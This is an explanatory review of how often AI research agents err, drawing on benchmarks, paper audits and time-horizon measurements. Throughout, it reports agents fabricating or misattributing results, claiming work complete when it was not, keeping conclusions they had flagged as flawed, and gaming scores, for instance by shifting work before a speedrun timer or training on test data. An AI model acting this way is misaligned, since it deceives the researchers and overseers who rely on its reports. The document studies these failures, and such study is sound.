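# How error-prone AI agents are at machine learning research, and what that implies

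## What research agents do and what counts as an error

A research agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that uses tools such as a command line and web search to plan, code, run and report experiments with little or no human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from other systems by whether the system itself or a person writing prompts chooses the next step. Automated science is older than language models. A "Robot Scientist" was forming and testing hypotheses about yeast genes twenty years ago, and in the 2010s programs searched for better neural network designs. Those systems mostly worked on narrow problems with a built-in check on each result. Since 2024, systems such as the AI Scientist have attempted the whole process from idea to finished manuscript, usually without such a check.

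Agents have gone furthest in machine learning research because its experiments are computer programs. But the work is varied. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI split research at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, including monitoring training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working. Many experts expect that automating all of these tasks would greatly speed up AI progress.

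If agents often get this work wrong, their errors and the effort of checking for them may slow the growth of AI capabilities. Errors may also prevent an AI that helps train its successor from passing on its goals intact, whether those goals are good or bad.

### One project, step by step

In an invented example, an agent has to find out whether a new optimizer trains language models better than AdamW, a standard one. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's weights, its internal numbers, after each batch of training data. The agent writes a paper whose main claim is that the new optimizer cuts training loss by 2%, from 3.00 to 2.94, averaged over ten runs. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

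The agent first has to turn a question into something it can measure. People want better optimizers because training is expensive. Suppose the agent compares a new optimizer with AdamW after the same number of steps, but each step of the new optimizer takes 10% longer. The comparison is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the new optimizer makes training cheaper, because AdamW might have caught up in the extra time. Mistakes like this are common. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on 100 tasks from seven sciences. The agents were built on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 mini. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's work) read the code, logs and reports of all 800 runs, and in 68% of them it found a measure that did not fit the aim of the research.

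In the method, the usual mistake is a weak baseline, the existing technique that the new one has to beat. An agent that tries thirty learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for its own optimizer and only one for AdamW, the baseline, will probably find an improvement even if its optimizer is no better. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that forecast the heating and cooling load of buildings and reported that its simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%, but the network did little better than guessing the average every time. The agent called this headline result "uninterpretable" in its own review, then opened the abstract with it. To guard against weak baselines, the evaluation rules for an optimizer project in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) fix the AdamW settings before the search starts and give every candidate the same data, hardware and training time.

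Then the agent writes the code. Suppose its method section describes a correction term, but the program computes the term and never applies it to the weights. The program runs without crashing and the loss falls to 2.94 as before, but the correction term did not produce the 2% gain. Fei and colleagues' judge found that the code departed from the claimed method in 72% of runs.

The agent now starts ten training runs, each from a different random starting point, or seed, because the final loss varies a little by chance. One run diverges: its loss shoots up instead of falling. The agent drops it, averages the other nine and writes "ten seeds". A similar mismatch occurred in the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, mostly in the physical sciences, and an LLM judge audited the results. *Beyond fabrication*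 (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the judge's comments and found, among other things, a paper with ten seeds in the text and nine in the records. An agent can also fail to notice that some runs never started. In the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that its experiments were complete, but built the checklist from its launch script instead of its plan. The program showed 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

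When analyzing results, an agent can mistake luck for an effect. If it tries forty variants of the optimizer and keeps the one with the lowest loss on a fixed set of test text, part of the gain will come from how well that variant happens to suit that text. An appendix to *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that searched for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. Across 34 candidate methods, the error on the six models available to the agent fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

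The agent's last step is to write up its results. It may report the 2.94 as the average of ten runs when it was the best single run, or turn a result at one model size into a claim about language models in general. Agents often notice such problems. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent identified a serious flaw during its own review but delivered the conclusion unrevised.

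Coding faults are a small share of the errors. Crashes, numerical faults and other engineering problems made up 7.9% of the failures that Fei and colleagues' judge recorded, although seven of their 45 categories covered such problems. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where agents tried to rediscover known findings, most errors arose in planning the research and drawing conclusions. This is roughly what one would expect, because an agent that hits a crash gets an error message and can try again, whereas a bad comparison produces no message.

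### Kinds of error

These mistakes differ in what someone would have to check to find them. The table shows what each term means in the optimizer example. The last four rows name specific ways a result can mislead. These are usually silent errors, though many silent errors, such as the unused correction term, are ordinary bugs.

| Term | Meaning | In the optimizer example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | A run crashes, stops early or scores badly, so anyone looking at the outcome can see that it failed | The loss climbs instead of falling |
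| Silent error | A mistake leaves a plausible result, and only a check of the work behind it brings the mistake to light | The code never applies the correction term, yet the loss looks normal |
| Fabrication | The agent reports a number or an experiment that it never produced | No run ever gave 2.94 |
| Misattribution | The agent reports a real number as the result of a different experiment, metric or run | 2.94 comes from one run and stands in the paper as the average of ten |
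| Selective reporting | The agent makes many attempts and presents the best without properly saying so | Forty variants tried, one in the paper |
| Specification gaming | The agent raises the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task | The agent trains the model on the text meant for testing it |

In the one benchmark where researchers have measured the split, misattribution is far more common than fabrication, although fabrication gets the most attention. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced a sample of reported numbers back to the agents' files. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 appeared in the files but referred to something else. One agent, for example, reported the standard deviation of a different run as the error of its proposed method. The other six appeared nowhere in the files, which does not prove that the agents invented them, since an agent may compute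 a value and never save it. Searching the files for a reported value such as "2.94" can therefore expose a number that no run produced, but it will miss one that belongs to the wrong run.

Specification gaming can also happen without concealment. Fei and colleagues asked an agent to learn the solution of an equation from pairs of inputs and outputs, but the accompanying notes happened to state the exact solution. The agent submitted that formula without opening the training data, explained its reasoning openly, and scored almost perfectly. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that when agents departed from standard techniques on scored AI research tasks, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than produced a valid new method.

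Human researchers make silent errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' errors may be harder to spot, because training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to the people judging it. Finding such errors also requires records that many developers don't release. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had the seeds or logs an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

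### Automatically scored tasks and open-ended research

How visible these errors are depends heavily on the kind of task. In an automatically scored task, a program grades the outcome against a fixed metric. *AI R D Evaluation Report* presented RE-Bench, an early set of seven such tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each task supplied a starting solution, a machine with one to six high-end chips and a way to score progress. The optimizer project could become such a task with the instruction "Get this model's loss on unseen text below 2.94 within one hour on this machine." A scoring program runs the agent's code and records the loss. It ignores the write-up, so a misattributed number there doesn't affect the grade, but a bug that ruins training produces a bad score. The program misses problems that leave the score unchanged or improve it, above all specification gaming and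 luck.

In open-ended research, such as finding out why a new optimizer helps and where it stops helping, the agent must also decide what to test and what would count as an answer. No metric gets worse when the agent tests the wrong explanation, and its written argument can look finished even when the experiments behind it are broken. About half of the 15 research directions in Lee and colleagues' benchmark are open-ended in this sense, as are 70 of Fei and colleagues' 100 tasks. Fei and colleagues argue that adding a metric does not solve the problem, because agents then start fitting their work to the grader. In mathematics, programs called proof assistants can check every step of a formal proof. Machine learning experiments have no equivalent, since a program can confirm that the loss is 2.94 but cannot confirm that the optimizer is the reason.

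The evidence on what agents can do shows the same division. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists optimizing defined metrics among the things AI has already shown it can do, and end-to-end research projects as an obvious gap. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports fast gains on the capabilities that matter for AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment, and that when METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness is partly due to training, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works best where a program can check whether the model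 succeeded.

Researchers who want to grade open-ended work therefore need another kind of grader. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that anonymous peer review is a poor choice because reviewers are overstretched and their verdicts are partly random. The alternatives are experts who know the problem well and LLM judges with access to the files, and each has its own error rate.

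### How to read an error rate

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per claim or per paper. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its claims wrong, and each of its papers makes 20 claims whose errors are independent of one another. The probability that all 20 claims are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so about 64% of papers contain at least one error. In general, with an error rate *p* per claim and *n* claims per paper, the share of papers with at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the same 5% rate per claim, 23% of papers with 5 claims would contain an error, as would 92% of papers with 50 claims. Cutting the rate per claim to 1% lowers the figure for papers with 20 claims to 18%.

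In practice, errors cluster in some papers, so fewer papers contain one than the overall error rate would suggest. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the judge applied 2,376 integrity checks to 135 papers, or nearly 18 per paper. About 20% of the checks failed (469), and about 84% of the papers failed at least one (114). If the failures had been independent and equally likely on every check, only about 2% of the papers would have passed all their checks. In fact 16% did, all from three of the nine agents.

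The share of papers that fail also depends on whether a single flaw is enough to fail one. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent in that benchmark, passed 97.8% of its integrity checks. Under a strict rule that allows no failed checks, 73% of its papers were clean, compared with 87% if passing 90% of the checks was enough. The strict rule fails a paper that used nine seeds instead of ten, just as it fails one whose central method never ran. A high failure rate under that rule is therefore a reason to check the work, but it doesn't prove that every conclusion is false.

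The results also depend on the grader. The official judge in that benchmark was GPT-6 Astra, the same model as the top-scoring agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, while the official judge had passed 6. On this sample, both judges ranked the developers in the same order, with OpenAI's agents cleanest. Fei and colleagues tested their judge against experts on 50 runs. The experts had also marked about 85% of the failures it flagged, and it found about 81% of the failures they marked, so the percentages Fei and colleagues report are estimates with some error.

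Differences between models can be larger than any of this. Fei and colleagues' judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. Newer versions can do much better than the ones they replace. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 produced no clean papers out of 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 produced four, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced six and GPT-6 Astra produced eleven. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) concludes that a limit found in one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that a failure is most informative when someone repeats the same test as new models arrive.

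## Benchmarks that a program can score

When a program grades the outcome, anyone can count how often agents fail and compare failure rates across years. In 2024 and early 2025, agents failed most of the research tasks on these benchmarks. Failure rates have since fallen so fast that many published figures are for long-outdated models.

### Early results and their successors

Agents got one of the lowest scores on record in *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tests them on complete experiments. Its 461 tasks come from 51 influential AI papers. Each task gives the agent a research question and incomplete starter code, and the agent has to form a hypothesis, design and write the experiment, run it and analyze the results. The agents, which used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, scored 20–35% on single aspects such as design or code correctness, but only 0.5% of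 their experiments were complete and ran.

That gap is about what we would expect if an agent's success on each part of an experiment were independent of the others. An agent that gets each of four parts right 27% of the time would get all four right 0.5% of the time (0.27⁴). Scores for whole experiments can also rise quickly as agents improve, since an agent that gets each part right 90% of the time would complete 66% of its experiments.

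Other early tests required agents to reproduce published work. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) had them rebuild the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch, with an LLM judge grading the work against a detailed rubric. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the credit. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) was easier because it supplied each paper's code, which the agent had to run before answering questions about the output. The best agent at first solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, which rose to 95% after the researchers corrected grading mistakes. Most of that model's apparent failures were therefore faults in the benchmark, and the same may be true of other tests where agents now score near the maximum.

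MLE-bench tests engineering with 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset, and counts how often an agent's entry would have earned a medal. *When Agents Train Algorithms* reports that the researchers checked for copying by having GPT-4o search the agents' logs for forbidden downloads and by comparing each entry with the top 50 human ones. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Machine learning engineering on MLE-bench (All)*, lists a medal rate of 17.1% for AIDE, an early agent, and 50.7% for an agent from the company Leeroo in January 2026. Agents did worse in research competitions, which call for new methods. In *MLRC-Bench*, the best agent, which used a Gemini model from December 2024, closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry.

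On RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, whether agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. In late 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents made fast early progress and then gained little from extra time.

### Time horizons

METR now summarizes progress by the length of task that a model can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on RE-Bench, on a collection of software tasks called HCAST and on 66 shorter tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the estimates up to date. For each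 model, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, which is the task length at which that chance is one half, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take humans, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

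The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in the original data, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, they also usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

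The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. METR's standard analysis treats the average time of the successful human attempts as the exact length of a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which humans failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong too, but this has not been tested.

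Rapid improvement makes models harder to measure, because a test can locate a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails, and those tasks now take people days. In January 2026, METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of them and estimated the rest. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. New tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

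Tasks that depend on judgment are even harder to score, and METR has few of them. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, but even these show some progress. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Anthropic also added to the difficulty by redacting most of the evidence that mattered most to the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

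### What 50% success means for someone who needs a right answer

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. How much this matters depends on whether the user can recognize a failure. Suppose a program can test whether the agent's optimizer reaches a loss of 2.94 within an hour. The user can then run the agent five times and keep an attempt that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one will pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). But they may not be independent. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 50%, and running it again on a task it failed doesn't help.

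If no program can test the answer, the user has five reports and no easy way to tell which to believe. A project that needs five such results to be right has a 3% chance of getting them all in a single pass.

The horizon is much shorter for a user who needs a higher success rate. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%; these estimates are slightly earlier than the one Cotra gives. The two points imply a *β* of about 0.53. Extending the same curve gives about 14 minutes at 90% success and about 3 minutes at 95%.

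The last two figures are rough. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the curve gives little information about where in that range a model becomes reliable.

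The curve also suggests that the failure rate on a given task falls more slowly than one might expect from the doubling time. If *β* stays at 0.53 and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best model a year from now will still fail about 23% of the time on a task that today's best model fails half the time. Cutting the failure rate to 5% would take almost two and a half years. Newer models may have a steeper curve, which would shorten that time.

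AI may also succeed more often on benchmark tasks than on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined OpenAI and Google data on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. In Faisal's summary, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam used projected horizons rather than METR's direct measurements. But a large gap is plausible, since everyday tasks often lack the clear instructions and definite endpoint that a benchmark needs.

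### Inventing a method

Most of these benchmarks reward an agent for making one thing work. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent methods that work more widely. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning. In each, the agent must improve one component, such as an optimizer, and the result is tested in at least three settings. Agents can't edit the scoring code, and if a task lets them redesign the model, its size is capped so that they can't win by making it bigger. They start with working code for at least three strong human methods and can test their own work up to three times.

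The worst human method on each measure scores 0 and the best scores 50. No single human method is best on every measure, so the best ones averaged 42.6 over the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. Opus 4.6 did beat the human methods in optimization and theory, by 50.1 to 41.3, and in robotics.

Most of the models, the weaker ones, did better when the researchers asked for engineering improvements instead of a new method. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same on both. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they were given and presented the combination as new. However, these models were from early 2026 and had only three tests each, far fewer than a human researcher would expect.

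*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, covers 153 runs with 18 models on the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Each agent had eight high-end chips and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than a week. Claude Fable 5 did best. It started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and reduced that to 3,010 within a day and 2,726 after almost nine days. Claude Opus 5 got to 2,920 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 3,042. No run produced a fundamentally new method.

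The starting figure shows how much a record depends on the strictness of the check. The contest's leaderboard had accepted the same recipe at 3,250 steps, but it passed Prime Intellect's check only at 3,290. That check trains the recipe eight times from seeds the agent can't change, and the average loss must be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe would clear that margin by luck alone about once in a thousand tries. The 40-step difference matters because some agents gained little more than that. GPT-5.5's best recipe took 3,234 steps, which is 56 fewer than Prime Intellect's 3,290 but only 16 fewer than the leaderboard's 3,250.

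The same caution applies to the human record. The leaderboard had not yet accepted the latest human claim, 2,600 steps. By Prime Intellect's count, Fable 5 closed 82% of the distance from the baseline to that claim. If the claim also lost 40 steps under the stricter check, Fable 5 would have closed 87%. The rankings are noisy too. Two runs of the same model with the same software finished about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one.

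### False success

A fixed metric can also reward work that doesn't deserve it. In a 2026 speedrun on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Fable found a real improvement that beat the previous record, which was to train on smaller images at first. But most of the measured speedup came from specification gaming. Fable moved work to before the timer started, added a pause so that the chip could cool down, and resubmitted equivalent code in the hope of landing on a faster machine. In its notes, it distinguished these tricks from "genuine" speedups, but it used them anyway. The researchers had to regrade its solution by hand to find out how much of the gain was real.

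Older models gamed the same test less persistently, so greater ability didn't make the score more trustworthy. The design of the test matters more. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, agents passed the statistical check by exploiting the number of training runs. For the 153 runs, the company fixed the seeds and locked the checking program. An LLM monitor audited the runs every hour and found no cheating across hundreds of reports. When Lyu and colleagues removed another safeguard, the limit on model size, agents sometimes beat the best human method by submitting a larger model.

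Some false success involves no trick. Lyu and colleagues used an automated search to improve methods, showing it scores for only two of the three test settings. The visible scores held steady or rose, but performance on the hidden setting fell.

An agent's message that the work is complete is weaker evidence than any of these scores. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its tasks and always reports success when it does, but also claims completion in three-quarters of its failed runs. Only 57% of its completion messages are then true. In general, if *p* is the success rate and *f* is the share of failures reported as complete, the share of true messages is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Raising the success rate to 80% with the same *f* raises this share to 84%. False completion messages do no harm on a benchmark, but elsewhere they can turn a visible failure into a silent error if the user has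 no other evidence.

### What a score leaves out

Scores also don't reveal errors that cause an agent to abandon a good idea. Weaker models in Prime Intellect's runs rejected whole families of methods after a single seed, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalization, a useful technique, because of bugs in its own scaling code. Its final recipe was valid and passed the check at 3,120 steps, so the score doesn't show the mistake. In open-ended research, the same bug could lead to a published finding that row normalization doesn't help.

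Stronger models handled uncertainty better. They repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and went back to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Most models found similar ideas, and their scores differed largely because of how they ran and interpreted experiments. A score can therefore be good evidence of careful experimental work, at least when the goal is fixed and feedback arrives quickly.

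Choosing which experiments to run is a different skill. On five language model tasks, Lyu and colleagues replaced two of the three full-size tests with a budget that agents could divide among smaller models and shorter runs, much as human researchers do. Four of the five agents then did worse despite having more options, including Claude Opus 4.6, which used its budget aggressively. The fifth, GPT-5.4, improved while using little of its budget.

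The fast trend may also be partly specific to work that a program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. Fable 5's record has been verified, and its recipe trains one small model in 2,726 steps, but Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods from such a contest would work at larger scales or be used in real training.

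## Audits of papers written by agents

An audit compares an agent's paper with its code, logs and result files. This matters because people who use the paper depend on what it says, and programs that score a model's loss usually ignore it. In the main audits so far, the share of papers with a serious mismatch ranges from 5% for one agent to 100% for several others. The range partly reflects real differences between agents and partly differences in what the auditors counted.

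### Early systems

Sakana AI released the AI Scientist in 2024. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently with GPT-4o in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it for ways to cut the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors it couldn't fix. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained incorrect or invented numbers.

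Cross-validation tests a model by dividing the data into parts and holding out each part in turn. In one experiment, The AI Scientist studied a version that saves energy by adjusting the number of parts. The plan was to try two, three, four and five parts, but the code used two every time. The AI Scientist also didn't rerun ordinary cross-validation for comparison, then reported that the energy-saving version performed better. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because that version can only save energy.

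The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed their most serious errors. It also recommended rejecting nine of ten human papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejections were weak evidence that a paper was bad. The test covered one topic and one small dataset. The seven papers cost about $6 each in model fees.

The second version of the system, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), produced the first fully AI-written paper to pass peer review. The team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organizers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned.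 Workshops typically accept 60–80% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences.

This result doesn't give a success rate, because people chose the best work at two points. They picked three of the system's approximately forty ideas, ran each several times, and submitted the best paper on each.

The successful paper tested whether a penalty during training helps a network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and concluded that it doesn't. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data, so the test was a poor measure of how the network handles anything new. They also found a caption that misdescribed a loss curve and a figure that contradicted the text. The workshop's reviewers had asked for a clearer motivation and broader experiments, but didn't raise any of these problems.

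In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave ten machine learning research proposals to Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had an LLM judge inspect the results. In eight of the ten, the agent invented its results, using synthetic or placeholder data instead of running a real experiment. Other papers often cite this as a fabrication rate of 80%. With only ten tasks, however, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, and Chen and colleagues chose the tasks for their suitability, not at random.

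In the case that Chen and colleagues traced in detail, the logs suggest that the agent did this because the experiment would not run. It wrote code to simulate results and reported those instead. It hid failures this way even when its instructions explicitly forbade fabrication.

Chen and colleagues also had the AI Scientist-v2, running on o4-mini, write one paper on each of the ten topics. Human annotators confirmed that almost all of these papers contained faked results and described methods that the code did not implement. The workshop experiment had used the same system, but people discarded the worse attempts before review.

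### Reviewing with and without the code

Human reviewers in that study caught some invented results from the text alone. One noticed a reported score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should score about 0.5. But the LLM judge, which could read the code and logs, caught more invented results than the reviewers did.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared the two kinds of review on a larger scale. Three agents (Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5) each wrote three papers per topic on 13 computer science topics. The resulting 117 papers cost about $9 each.

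First, an automated reviewer scored only the manuscripts, on a ten-point scale. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, and human submissions to ICLR 2025 averaged 5.42. This comparison is weak because the automated reviewer barely distinguished accepted human papers from rejected ones, giving them 5.59 and 5.34 respectively. Human reviewers had given them 6.54 and 5.02.

Next, the three agents reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. Average scores fell to 4.60 for Claude Code, 4.51 for Codex and 3.38 for Kimi Code. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from about half a point to about a tenth of a point. It's unclear how much of the drop came from seeing the files, because Zhang and colleagues changed the reviewer at the same time.

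The researchers' manual inspection is better evidence. Two of them examined each paper alongside its files and found that the problems differed greatly among the three agents.

| Share of papers with the problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings disagree with the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Nonexistent or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
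| Too few datasets, models or seeds | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The first row, which Zhang and colleagues call "fabricated results", covers more than fabrication. It includes papers whose stated settings differ from the code, and it doesn't separate invented numbers from misattributed ones. Some of the numbers were invented, such as the scores Kimi Code reported for baselines it had never run.

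Codex had a low rate of mismatches between its papers and its files, but it often presented its work as a pilot study and tested very little, so there was less to misreport. Claude Code ran more thorough experiments, and its papers disagreed with its files about six times as often. An agent can have a low error rate partly because it attempts less, so comparisons of error rates should also account for how much each agent tried to establish.

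Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. When Codex repeated its GPU-dependent topics on more powerful GPUs, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that the agents were limited by poor experimental design rather than a shortage of computing power.

### Papers held to scientists' conditions

In both of those studies the agents chose their own ideas, so a bad paper could reflect a bad idea or bad execution. Lee and colleagues separated the two by having ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, propose 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and state what a successful paper would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 drafted these conditions as checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents saw the conditions before they started.

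Only three of the 15 problems are classed as machine learning, although some of the chemistry and materials problems also involve training models. Four are in quantum computing, and the rest are in plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science, imaging and color perception. One problem is to find a faster way to choose which measurements to take when reconstructing an unknown function, and another is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The results are therefore evidence about computational science in general, and only partly about machine learning.

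The agents had internet access, no time limit and, on six of the problems, eight high-end chips. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times so that it could check and improve its work.

An LLM judge then graded each paper on three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper matches the work behind it and makes no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied the required paper, code and records.
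- **Sufficiency:** the paper meets the scientist's conditions for success.

A paper met a condition only if it passed every item under that condition. Of the 135 papers, 21 met the integrity condition, one met the completeness condition and none met the sufficiency condition. The paper that met the completeness condition came from GPT-6 Astra and also met the integrity condition.

The table gives each agent's results out of 15 papers, from Lee and colleagues, with running times from Alfaqeeh and colleagues.

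| Agent | Passed every integrity item | Passed 90% of integrity items | Passed 90% of sufficiency items | Median hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
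| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |

Claude Fable 5's results show why the integrity check has to come first. Two of its papers met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success, but neither passed 90% of the integrity items, so a reader couldn't safely rely on their apparent success.

Papers from longer runs had lower integrity scores overall, but this relationship disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the problem. The slowest agents did badly, but this doesn't mean that long runs cause errors.

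The 114 papers that failed on integrity mostly misdescribed real work. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 of them, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. It also found 23 in which the agent had used test data during development. Only two papers, one by Kimi K3 and one by GLM-5.3, presented hard-coded values as experimental results.

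The zero for sufficiency is harder to interpret. In 83 papers the agent missed a scientific target, but nobody had solved these problems before, and some targets may be out of reach. Lee and colleagues didn't have human researchers attempt the same problems under the same rules, so we don't know how often a person would meet every condition. Completeness is also strict, and in 128 papers the agent failed to supply adequate files or records, such as a log for each seed or a dated plan written before the final tests. A finding with a missing log may still be correct, but it can be impossible to check.

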